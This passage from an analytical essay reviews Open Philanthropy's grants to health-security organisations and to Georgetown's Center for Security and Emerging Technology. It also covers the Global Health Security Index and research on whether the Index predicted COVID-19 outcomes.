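The next exercise moved further towards ordinary pandemics. CHS held Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation in New York on 18 October 2019. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists only Open Philanthropy as a funder. The 15 players included executives from Marriott, Lufthansa and Johnson & Johnson, the head of China's disease control agency, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA who also advised NTI on biology. They spent three and a half hours on medical supplies, trade and travel, finance, and communication.

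In this scenario, a coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people. It resembles SARS, except that people with mild symptoms spread it more easily. The outbreak starts on pig farms in Brazil, accelerates in crowded cities and travels by air to Portugal, the United States, China and other countries. Cases double every week in the early months, and no vaccine is possible in the first year. After 18 months, 65 million people have died, less than 1% of the world's population. The disease is expected to eventually become a routine childhood infection.

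The name Event 201 reflects the idea that small and large outbreaks belong to one series. CHS counted about 200 epidemic events a year, and the exercise's pandemic is the next one. The seven recommendations follow from this idea. Governments should plan how to use companies' logistics in a pandemic, enlarge international stockpiles, keep trade and travel moving, and pay for vaccine production that can expand quickly. Business leaders should press for more preparedness, international organisations should limit the economic damage, and governments and companies should prepare to counter false information. None of the recommendations deals with engineered pathogens, laboratory accidents or biological weapons.

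The choice of a natural virus probably reflects the audience, since an airline can plan for a pandemic but can do little about a terrorist laboratory. The exercise also covered problems that a far worse pandemic would cause, such as border closures and hoarding. Yet Open Philanthropy, whose staff had ranked deliberate attacks as the largest source of catastrophic risk, paid for an exercise that left them out.

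### What the Global Health Security Index measured

Six days after Event 201, NTI, CHS and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, published a ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics. NTI modelled it on its own nuclear security index. In a write-up of a planning grant, Open Philanthropy said that countries unprepared for a pandemic could still score highly on the closest existing tool, WHO's Joint External Evaluation. It said an independent ranking would face less political pressure and might embarrass governments into spending more.

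Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues (2019), in *Global Health Security Index*, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100. They asked 140 questions about each, grouped into six categories:

- preventing the emergence or release of pathogens
- detecting and reporting epidemics
- responding quickly
- treating the sick and protecting health workers
- complying with international norms
- the wider risk environment, such as political instability

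In the 2019 Global Health Security Index, detection and response carried the most weight, at roughly 19% each, and the risk environment the least, at roughly 13%. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries advised on the framework. The researchers used only public information, so secret government plans received no credit, and some questions covered whether a country had tested a capacity in an exercise or a real emergency. The Economist Intelligence Unit invited every government to check the data on its country, and 16 replied. The average score was 40.2, and the average for high-income countries was 51.9. The main finding was that no country was fully prepared. How well the ranking predicted countries' performance against COVID-19 was later disputed.

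Open Philanthropy gave $476,859 for planning the project in February 2017 and, according to its records, $3,556,773 to produce the Index from July 2018, for a total of about $4 million. Gates Foundation's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2017) lists a $250,000 contribution. The Robertson Foundation also contributed.

Cameron and colleagues wrote that the GHS Index included indicators of countries' capacity to reduce GCBRs, and its website refers readers to the 2017 definition for context. Some of the prevention questions are directly relevant to an engineered pandemic, particularly those about laboratory security and research that could be misused. But each country's overall score combines these with vaccination, hospital capacity and much else, so a country could improve its rank considerably without making such a pandemic less likely.

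National scores also fit the 2017 definition badly. A GCBR is a disaster that exceeds the world's *collective* ability to respond, and the average of 195 national scores doesn't measure that ability. Cameron and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, writing that some new biological risks might be beyond the control of individual governments.

They weakened the distinction further by introducing a second term alongside GCBRs, "high-consequence biological events", for outbreaks that could overwhelm national or international capacity. Their examples included outbreaks in war zones, a problem that Ebola responders in the Democratic Republic of Congo were then struggling with. The 2017 definition had used much the same test, loss of control, to identify a global catastrophe. On balance, the Index measured ordinary preparedness, though some of its questions were relevant to catastrophe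 and its introduction used catastrophe to explain why preparedness mattered.

### The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative

The fellowship that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (CHS) began in 2012 brought people into the field more slowly. It is part-time, with three workshops of several days each, and takes graduate students and working professionals. CHS's *Center announces fellows accepted to 2026 ELBI class* reports more than 270 applicants for that year. If the class still has about 28 fellows, the fellowship accepts about one applicant in ten.

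Open Philanthropy supported the fellowship because it was concerned that biosecurity had too few experts and that specialists in different parts of the field rarely worked together. It also paid for activities to keep former fellows in touch. Its write-up did not mention catastrophic risk. A fellow might come to work on it, but the programme was for biosecurity as a whole.

More than 330 people have now completed the fellowship. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS announces fellows accepted to ELBI class of 2025* lists people from a US senator's office, the research organisation RAND, the UN's disarmament institute and a national commission on biotechnology. These were their employers when they joined, so the list shows whom the programme attracts but little about what fellows do afterwards. The clearest individual case is Yassif, a former fellow who was a vice president of NTI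 by 2023, though she might have had much the same career without the fellowship.

### Grants to other health-security groups

Open Philanthropy also supported three other Washington organisations. These were its main grants to them up to 2020:

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | February 2017 | $476,859 | Planning the Index |
| | October 2017 | $6 million | Biosecurity programme, three years |
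| | July 2018 | $3,556,773 | Producing the Index, two years |
| | November 2018 | $1,904,942 | Projects to reduce GCBRs, three years |
| | 2020 | $8 million | Biosecurity programme, three years |
| Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | April 2015 | $300,000 | Initial activities |
| | 2016 | $1.8 million, including a later top-up | General support |
| | January 2018 | $2,588,162 | General support, two years |
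| | 2020 | $2.97 million | General support |
| Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security | March 2017 | $3.5 million | General support, three years |
| | February 2018 | $44,627 | Data on Libya's preparedness |
| | 2020 | $2.4 million | Final support, about two years |

NTI was the closest of the three to catastrophic risk, because it already worked on weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. Former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded it in 2001. Open Philanthropy explained the $6 million grant by citing NTI's record in nuclear security, its skill in dealing with foreign governments and its new head of biology, Elizabeth Cameron, who had run global health security and biodefence on the White House National Security Council staff. NTI planned to work with China, develop norms for research that could be misused and look for new ways to detect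 outbreaks. About $2.1 million was for staff, $2.65 million for direct project costs and $750,000 for ideas that came up later. Open Philanthropy still expected only "a moderate level of engagement with GCR [global catastrophic risk] concepts".

A year later, Open Philanthropy funded a more specialised programme, giving the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) $1.9 million to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention and reduce threats from states. NTI announced both the grant and Yassif's hiring to carry out the work in *NTI Receives Grant to Further Efforts to Counter Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. Claire Zabel investigated this grant in Yassif's place. Open Philanthropy had increased NTI's engagement with catastrophic risk by paying for one of its own staff to go there, which was more direct than asking a mainstream group to change its priorities.

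The Blue Ribbon Study Panel, now the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, was less focused on catastrophic risk, Open Philanthropy's main concern. The panel lobbied for changes in US biodefence policy, and Open Philanthropy conceded in 2016 that the government's aims in this area were "not perfectly aligned" with reducing catastrophic risk, though they overlapped substantially. The funder justified renewing its support by pointing to the panel's influence, since bills in both houses of Congress already contained language resembling two of the panel's three main recommendations. It planned to judge the grant by whether the panel won allies in Congress, whether officials adopted its proposals and whether the biodefence budget grew, but not by whether any of this made a global catastrophe less likely.

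Georgetown's centre specialised in the International Health Regulations and in helping countries strengthen their health systems. It intended to study responses to biological attacks, find out how best to build laboratory networks, and audit government spending through the Global Health Security Agenda. Open Philanthropy expected its grant to free slightly more than half of the core staff's time from government contracts, the same benefit it had sought at CHS. Good Ventures' *Center for Global Health Science and Security* (2018) also describes a small grant to collect data in Libya, partly as a trial for other unstable countries where such data are hard to get. In 2020 Open Philanthropy called its last general grant to the centre an "exit grant".

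### How visible the catastrophic share remained

Between 2015 and 2018 the three groups received about $20.2 million through these grants. Only the $1.9 million for NTI's special projects, or 9%, had reducing GCBRs as its stated purpose. The true share was higher, because NTI's $6 million grant also covered relevant work, such as norms for dangerous research. Including all of that grant would raise the share to 39%, which is certainly too high. CHS planned to devote a third of its own work to GCBRs, which is within this range, but nobody set a comparable share for the other groups.

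Catastrophic risk stayed visible in work specifically dedicated to it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* describes a continuing project of that name, and when Open Philanthropy gave NTI a further $8 million in 2020, it listed these risks first among the programme's aims. The term was much less prominent in work for a wide audience. The Clade X exercise featured an engineered virus but mostly recommended general preparedness, and the later Event 201 exercise did not feature an engineered virus.

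The funder had paid for some of this absorption. If ordinary and catastrophic outbreaks really do require mostly the same systems, it matters little whether an official builds a disease-surveillance network out of fear of influenza or of something worse. But measures that an ordinary outbreak would never require, such as limits on who can make a dangerous virus, received less attention. The research papers and NTI's work on weapons covered them, but only one of the six goals from Clade X did, and none of the seven recommendations from Event 201.

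## 2019–2021: The Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared with the health-security grants

In January 2019, two years after its grant to CHS, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant in AI policy, $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The new think tank would advise officials on how emerging technologies affect national and international security, beginning with AI. The grant was about as large as the nine that CHS received between 2016 and 2024 combined.

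Georgetown University announced CSET as the largest centre in the United States for AI and policy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, said that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than the supply. Open Philanthropy had found an established biosecurity think tank that needed independent money, but there was hardly an organisation to fund in AI policy. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, recalled in ChinaTalk's late 2025 interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that when she and her colleagues proposed a whole organisation for emerging technology and security, people asked whether they meant about four staff.

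### The five parts side by side

The funder's explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, allows a comparison with each part of the health-security model:

| Part of the model | CHS, January 2017 | CSET, January 2019 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected host | Leading US think tank in its field, founded in 1998 | New centre at an established university, led by people whom officials respected | Partial |
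| Mostly mainstream work | Two thirds general preparedness, one third catastrophic risk | Broad security analysis, with no share reserved for catastrophic risk | Partial |
| Shared systems | Ordinary preparedness also helps to prevent catastrophes | No such argument | None |
| Flexible money over several years | $16 million over three years, mostly unrestricted | $55 million over five years, free of short-term deliverables | Close |
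| Communications and talent | New communications staff, and a separate grant for a fellowship | Briefings for officials, and training for staff and students | Close |

Unlike CHS, which had almost two decades of work to point to, CSET was new and had to rely on its people for credibility. Matheny had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which runs research for the US intelligence agencies, and sat on a national commission on AI created by Congress. Open Philanthropy spoke off the record about him with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking, and concluded that they respected him. His founding team included a CIA specialist on Chinese technology, a former Pentagon planner for cyber policy and a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

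Several of these people also shared the funder's concerns. Open Philanthropy thought Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and shared its broad interest in cost-effective ways to do good. Toner, CSET's director of strategy, had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before she went to Beijing to study Chinese AI. CHS's leaders had given catastrophic risk a lower priority than the funder did, and the plan to spend a third of staff time on it narrowed that difference. A funder that helps to start an organisation can choose a leader it agrees with, which may be why Open Philanthropy saw no need to reserve a share of staff time at CSET. It had done something similar in 2018 by paying for Jaime Yassif's work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

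CSET's stated goals were to assess technological developments around the world, write reports and briefings with practical options for officials, and prepare people for policy jobs. None of these goals mentions catastrophe. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Robert Wiblin asked Toner whether CSET considered future systems that could reason generally and learn to act in unfamiliar areas, as people do. Toner said that she read about them at weekends but didn't consider them in her day job. CSET worked on decisions that officials would soon face, so the subject wasn't really "in our wheelhouse". Its research so far had concentrated on competition between the United States and China.

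In this respect CSET began further from catastrophic risk than CHS did after 2017. But AI that can't reason generally could also cause a disaster. Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer who investigated the CSET grant, described one nearly two years later in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. He imagined a few narrow AI systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and accidentally start a large war. A centre that advised the Pentagon on everyday uses of AI could have some influence over that risk.

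Muehlhauser also gave a general reason for supporting mainstream work. Open Philanthropy wanted to improve the outcome of "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Much of the work it funded would deal with more immediate problems, and the people doing it need not care about transformative AI, provided the work had a decent chance of improving that outcome. This is the closest parallel to the reasoning behind CHS's two-thirds share. For CHS, though, Open Philanthropy could name the systems that served both purposes, such as disease surveillance and the distribution of medicines. Under Muehlhauser's condition, the funder has to judge for each grant whether the ordinary work helps.

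Both centers received flexible funding, but it served different purposes. CHS needed unrestricted funds so that it could give up government contracts. CSET had no such contracts and started with the independence that CHS was trying to recover. According to CSET, its second director, Dewey Murdick, said in 2021 that its funding was "unique among think tanks" because researchers could choose the most important topics without short-term deliverables, but the CHS grant had offered much the same freedom four years earlier.

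Both organisations worked to reach officials, but CHS wanted to expand its advocacy as well as its communications. CSET's *Funding Policy* rules out advocacy and lobbying, although researchers may give their own assessment of which measures would improve security. CHS's fellowship was for people from other institutions, while CSET mostly trained its own employees, some of whom had left by 2021 for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that more than 70 of the university's students had worked on CSET's reports as research assistants.

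### Technology Roulette

Open Philanthropy's case for CSET relied on what officials believed rather than on shared systems. It expected progress in AI to bring more frequent demands for government action, including large funding decisions and regulation. Whether such action helped or harmed would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so good advice could matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy also thought officials in national security and foreign policy focused too much on staying ahead of rivals.

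That second point came from *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig accepted that the US military had good reasons to seek technological superiority. But he argued that superiority "is not synonymous with security", and he expected the national security establishment to lose control of some of what it created.

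The main justification for superiority is that it strengthens deterrence. Danzig replied that deterrence can discourage deliberate attacks but not accidents, because nobody decides to have an accident. New technologies also spread soon after someone develops them, so an American advance eventually gives destructive power to other countries, whose safety standards are likely to be lower and worse funded. As these complex systems multiply and interact, more can go wrong. Danzig concluded that progress towards superiority should be expected to increase the risk of losing control, by an amount nobody could reliably estimate.

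Danzig expected three kinds of trouble: accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which are properties of a whole system that none of its parts has alone. He saw the First World War as an emergent effect of the way countries had adapted to new technology. He thought that keeping a human involved in each decision would help little, and less as time went on. Instead, he thought the military should plan for failures and design its systems to limit the damage and recover quickly. It should also work with opponents on agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans, norms and treaties, which would be the hardest task.

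Some of this is familiar from health security. Governments already have to report certain outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, and Danzig listed pathogens with AI systems, computer viruses and radiation as things another country might release by accident. But his comparison was of dangers, and it has no bearing on how a philanthropist should fund a think tank.

Open Philanthropy agreed with Danzig and applied the argument to advanced AI. It considered accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks. Emergent effects included arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. A single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all these risks much worse, but officials who took them seriously might reduce them.

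Open Philanthropy had financial ties to the source it cited. It disclosed that it had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, and a list of grants by Muehlhauser includes two to CNAS for Danzig's work, in 2017 and 2018. The report is therefore good evidence of what Open Philanthropy believed, but poor evidence that security experts in general had come to the same view. It did reach some of them, as the speakers at CNAS's launch of the report in June 2018 included a former vice chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and managers from the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

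This argument makes CSET's value less certain than that of the general work at CHS. A disease-surveillance network can detect an engineered virus whatever threat the network was built for. A briefing on AI prevents an accident only if officials act on it, and an official who only wants to beat China can use the same briefing for that. CSET's events sometimes appealed to such officials. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists its first spring symposium, titled "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition".

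On the other hand, Toner argued for restraint when she testified in 2019 to a commission that advises Congress on the risks of dealing with China. She warned its members against treating AI as something they could keep inside American borders, because researchers published almost everything openly and many would leave if the government tried to stop them. She told Wiblin that AI was more like electricity than nuclear weapons, because it would gradually change everything a military does, and that it was too early to focus the discussion on AI weapons.

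She also had a modest view of how CSET could help. She doubted that anyone could carry out a grand strategy for AI, but thought that people with good technical knowledge could often shift a decision slightly by raising different considerations. Her example, which she admitted was grandiose, was Robert Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis. By one biographer's account, Kennedy influenced the outcome because he thought more about civilians than the others in the room. The funder's hopes for CSET similarly depended on people bringing concern about accidents into decisions.

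### The fear of regulating too early

Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might do harm by drawing attention to the links between AI and security. That attention might encourage heavy government involvement in AI, particularly regulation, which Open Philanthropy thought could be premature. The funder trusted CSET to communicate carefully and believed that CSET shared its caution.

It had expressed no such worry about CHS. In CHS's case, it regretted that the government had lost interest in biological threats and paid for advocacy to revive that interest.

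Muehlhauser later explained the difference by "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would be good or bad. Stricter rules for AI in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He was similarly unsure about faster AI development, which might improve politics through economic growth but would leave less time to prepare.

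In a footnote, Muehlhauser used invented numbers to show how much a risk of harm can lower a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. Now suppose the chance of benefit is still 40%, but there is a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The grant is twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

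Open Philanthropy described its approach as "hits-based", meaning it accepted many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The example shows that this approach tolerates failed grants better when they achieve nothing than when they backfire. Muehlhauser said he had met sign uncertainty (uncertainty about whether an action would do good or harm) more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas. In 2020 Open Philanthropy still had no concrete list of policies it wanted governments to adopt.

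This probably explains much of the difference between the two grants. It is hard to see how better disease surveillance would make a pandemic worse, so a funder could sensibly pay CHS to campaign for it. With AI, the funder didn't know what to campaign for, and a centre that offered analysis and trained future officials was a safer choice.

### Was the design borrowed?

Matheny is the clearest personal link between the two efforts. According to CSET's *Jason Matheny*, he once worked at the Center for Biosecurity, as CHS was then called. He also holds a master's degree in public health and a doctorate in applied economics from Johns Hopkins University, worked at its Applied Physics Laboratory and served on White House committees on biosecurity as well as AI. He therefore knew first-hand how a biosecurity think tank operated and could have applied that experience at CSET.

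No public statement shows that he did. When Open Philanthropy set out his qualifications, it mentioned his work in global health and his contribution to a World Bank book on disease control, but left out his time at the organisation that was then its largest biosecurity grantee. If the CHS grant had been the model, his experience there would have been an obvious qualification to mention. The grants also had different investigators. Yassif handled the 2017 grant to CHS, Andrew Snyder-Beattie handled its 2019 renewal, and Muehlhauser handled the CSET grant. The known overlap is therefore among the grantees' staff, which is weaker evidence that one programme shaped the other than a shared grantmaker would be.

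Open Philanthropy had supported a health-security centre at Georgetown since March 2017, but the shared university adds little evidence that the health-security grants were a template for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Matheny attributed the choice of Georgetown to its students and staff, its tradition of public service and its many alumni in government. The university said it was chosen over several other leading institutions because of its place in Washington policy circles and its commitment to ethics.

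When the people involved mentioned precedents, they chose other ones. Muehlhauser's essay opens with the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, when more than 27,000 nuclear weapons were at risk of falling into the wrong hands. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the danger. Ash Carter, later a secretary of defense, and his colleagues wrote a report for the task force, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn said afterwards the report had an "astounding effect". Later that year the two senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the Nunn-Lugar programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

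Here a modest private grant to respected experts led to a law worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Like the Carnegie task force, CSET gave security officials technical advice from people they already trusted. But Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He said he was not suggesting that the risks of AI resemble those of loose nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority. He also wrote long after the CSET grant, so the story may not have influenced the decision to make it. Nunn later co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grantees, but Muehlhauser didn't mention this.

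In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, a ChinaTalk interview from about 2023, Matheny compared CSET with two much older research organisations, the early RAND Corporation (a defence think tank) and Bell Labs (the research arm of a telephone company). He said that innovative groups often do well inside large institutions, and that CSET could draw on Georgetown in this way. Toner told ChinaTalk in 2025 that one of CSET's founding goals was to show other think tanks a different way to operate, with its own data scientists and translators. Neither mentioned CHS in these interviews. Murdick's description of CSET's funding as unique also suggests that he, at least, didn't think of CHS as a forerunner.

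Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, had a simpler theory: funders had no interest in what Chinese AI meant for national security until someone they trusted persuaded them, and CSET "only exists because of Jason Matheny". Toner didn't respond directly. The theory fits Open Philanthropy's write-up, where Matheny's leadership is a substantial part of the case for the grant. If it is right, Open Philanthropy built CSET around a person it already trusted, whereas CHS already existed when Open Philanthropy began to support it.

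The only evidence that Muehlhauser, Matheny and Toner copied the biosecurity grants is one job on Matheny's CV and some features that many grants share. All three had good opportunities to mention those grants and didn't. But their silence in a few public documents can't rule out borrowing, since funders need not list their influences and others, including the co-founder Holden Karnofsky, presumably had a say in so large a grant.

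### Accidents and assurance in CSET's research

If Open Philanthropy funded CSET so that officials would take accidents seriously, one might expect much of its research to be about accidents. By 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. The Hoya listed military AI, robotics patents and small data among their subjects, and CSET also became known for its research on China and computer chips. Neither the newspaper's coverage nor CSET's announcement that year included a count of the reports that dealt with accidents.

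Muehlhauser estimated that more than 90% of the 2019 grant supported AI governance. But he defined governance to include every norm, law and institution that might affect the results of AI, so a study of the AI workforce would count as much as one on failures in weapons.

Muehlhauser's examples of helpful work from the period are more informative. On managing competition to avoid catastrophic accidents, he listed *Technology Roulette* and writings by Paul Scharre of CNAS and Jack Clark, who writes an AI newsletter. On assurance, or finding good grounds for confidence that a system will behave as intended, his examples included a paper by Andrew Lohn and a report by Michèle Flournoy and her colleagues. Open Philanthropy paid for these through separate grants to Lohn, RAND and the consultancy WestExec. He credited CSET's newsletter for its coverage of AI governance, and his examples of useful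 data included Saif Khan's work on semiconductors, which CSET published.

The list was only a selection, but it suggests that in its first two years CSET was not the funder's main source of research on accidents. The centre did some work of its own, such as the 2021 policy brief *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* by Zachary Arnold and Toner. Lohn later joined CSET as a senior fellow.

Extreme risks moved closer to the centre of CSET's work only later. In 2025 Toner, by then its interim director, told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community but that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", meaning they were not convinced that AI with general human abilities was coming soon. CSET was hiring someone to work on the most advanced systems. In 2019 such systems had been too hypothetical for its evidence-based methods, but by 2025 researchers could test existing models and extrapolate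 from them.

That summer CSET held a closed workshop on whether AI could automate AI research. Its four priorities for 2026 are the security and governance of frontier AI, the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, and a project to map scientific research. The report describes the output of seven research teams but gives no figure for work on accidents or catastrophic risk. CHS had a planned share for comparable work, but there is no planned share or count for CSET.

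### The later grants and CSET's finances in 2026

Open Philanthropy gave CSET a further $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records another $38.92 million over three years. The three grants come to $101.92 million:

| Date | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million | Five years |
| January 2021 | $8 million | Not stated |
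| August 2021 | $38.92 million | Three years |

This is more than twice the $46.2 million that CHS received in its three general grants. CSET announced the 2021 increase as $42 million, about $3 million more than the August grant, and did not explain the difference. It said its total funding for 2019 to 2025 now exceeded $100 million. Murdick told the student newspaper that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one validated CSET's approach.

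By then Matheny had left to lead work on technology and national security in the Biden White House. In 2019 Open Philanthropy had written that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. It may have done so privately, but it increased its support substantially, and its short August 2021 write-up doesn't mention him. Either CSET had become less dependent on its founder than Open Philanthropy had feared, or two years of output had provided other reasons for confidence.

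CSET has since had to seek other funders. Its funding policy lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor that has given $10 million or more, and most other contributions have been far smaller. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *Georgetown University*, lists $275,000 for one year from October 2024, about 2% of the annual value of Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant.

CSET's annual report does not list Open Philanthropy among its donors for 2025, under that name or as Coefficient Giving. The report gives no reason, and the absence doesn't show that the relationship has ended, since money from the earlier grants was meant to last until 2025. The two largest donors that year were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and each gave at least $1 million. The minimum amounts for all listed donors add up to about $2.4 million, but the true total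 could be much higher because the top category has no upper limit.

Apple, Nvidia and the defence contractor Leidos also gave smaller sums. CSET's policy is to accept money only from donors who respect its intellectual independence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy worried that CHS couldn't speak freely about the government while the government paid for most of its work. As CSET replaces its original funder, it faces a similar question about technology companies, some of which have a direct interest in the AI policies it analyses.

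## 2020–2026: The pandemic tests the health-security approach, and the funder changes emphasis

The case for copying the health-security model depends partly on how well it worked in its own field. COVID-19 appeared within three months of the first Global Health Security Index and three years after Open Philanthropy's $16 million grant to CHS. Researchers could soon compare countries' preparedness scores with their death rates, and CHS had a chance to influence the response to the largest emergency its field had faced. Over the same years, Open Philanthropy put more emphasis on defences against pandemics far worse than COVID-19.

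### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

Early comparisons with countries' pandemic results cast doubt on the Index. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on four measures up to 15 May 2020: cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand, and the proportion of cases that had recovered. They weighted the four equally and compared the combined ranking with the Index. The correlation was −0.41, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, so countries with higher Index scores tended to do worse. The United States had the highest Index score in the world, 83.5 out of 100, but came 32nd in the combined ranking. The United Kingdom, second in the Index, came 35th. New Zealand came first with an Index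 score of 54.

Some of the data were poor. Luxembourg had the most cases per million, but it also did more tests per person than any of the others except Iceland, and more testing leads to more recorded cases. New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124%, which is impossible, and Britain's at less than 1%, presumably because hardly anyone there was reporting recoveries. But better figures wouldn't have vindicated the Index, because Britain had recorded 495 deaths per million people and New Zealand four.

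Many other researchers got similar results. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID-19*, reviewed 20 studies, of which 12 looked at deaths. Seven found more deaths where scores were higher, three found no link and three found fewer deaths. (These add up to 13 because one study's result reversed during the pandemic.)

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used a different measure and reached the opposite conclusion. For 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, they divided excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) by the number of COVID-19 deaths each country would have had at the United States' death rates for each age group. After adjustment for national income, an index score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21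 lower (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.37), or about 12% of the population-weighted average ratio of 1.79.

Part of the disagreement comes from how countries count deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* argues that countries with good laboratories and registries record more of their deaths. This makes them look worse in official figures. In Zambia, researchers who tested the dead found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the government had reported.

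Age made a bigger difference. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and to have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed the old. Before Ledesma and colleagues adjusted for age, even excess deaths had a slight positive correlation with the Index (0.11). After the adjustment, the correlation was −0.39.

The date of measurement also mattered, at least in Europe. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Abbey and colleagues covered only the period up to May 2020, when a country's results still depended heavily on how early the virus had arrived. That probably explains more of their finding than undercounting does, because most of their 36 countries kept reasonable records.

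The protective link depends, however, on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Many countries in Africa and Asia don't register all deaths, so researchers have to estimate the excess with statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), and the link disappeared when they substituted estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. For countries with scores below 40, IHME's figures are generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspected that the other two models rely too much on official counts. They may be right, but their result still depends on the countries with the weakest data on deaths. Several of them also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produced the Index, or for the Gates Foundation, which helped pay for it.

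Studies that adjust for age and undercounting don't always link preparedness to better outcomes either. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) also used IHME's estimates and made both adjustments, for 177 countries up to September 2021. But it analysed infection rates and death rates among the infected separately, and controlled for more background factors, including altitude, body weight and smoking. Neither outcome had a meaningful association with the preparedness indices. Infections were lower where people trusted each other and their government. If that association is causal, raising trust between people to Denmark's level everywhere might have prevented about 40% of infections.

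The most recent comparison, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids the modelled deaths by using only countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. There were 59 of these, most of them fairly rich. Higher Index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the link weakened, and in most years was not statistically significant, when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. Much of the overall link therefore reflected the difference between the two groups.

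The same pattern appears within the Index. In the analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, the "risk environment" category, which covers things like government effectiveness and inequality, had the strongest link with lower mortality and was the only category whose link held across all three sets of death estimates. Scores for laboratory security and for oversight of research that could be misused had no clear link after the income adjustment, as expected, since those measures are meant to stop a release and can do little once a virus is spreading. COVID-19 therefore did not test the parts of the Index most relevant to an engineered pandemic.

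Preparedness probably helped somewhat, and the early finding that it made things worse was mostly an artefact. But an effective government seems to have mattered more than any specific health-security capacity, and a grant to a think tank is unlikely to make a government more effective. The United States, for example, had the highest preparedness score but came 41st of 57 high-income countries even on Ledesma and colleagues' age-adjusted measure.

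### Advice and money in the American response

CHS had ready access to American officials. Its director, Thomas Inglesby, testified to a House committee on 4 March 2020, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security director Dr. Tom Inglesby testifies at US House* (2020). He later joined Joe Biden's transition team and served as senior adviser on COVID-19 at the health department and as White House coordinator for testing, according to WHO's *Dr Thomas V. Inglesby*.

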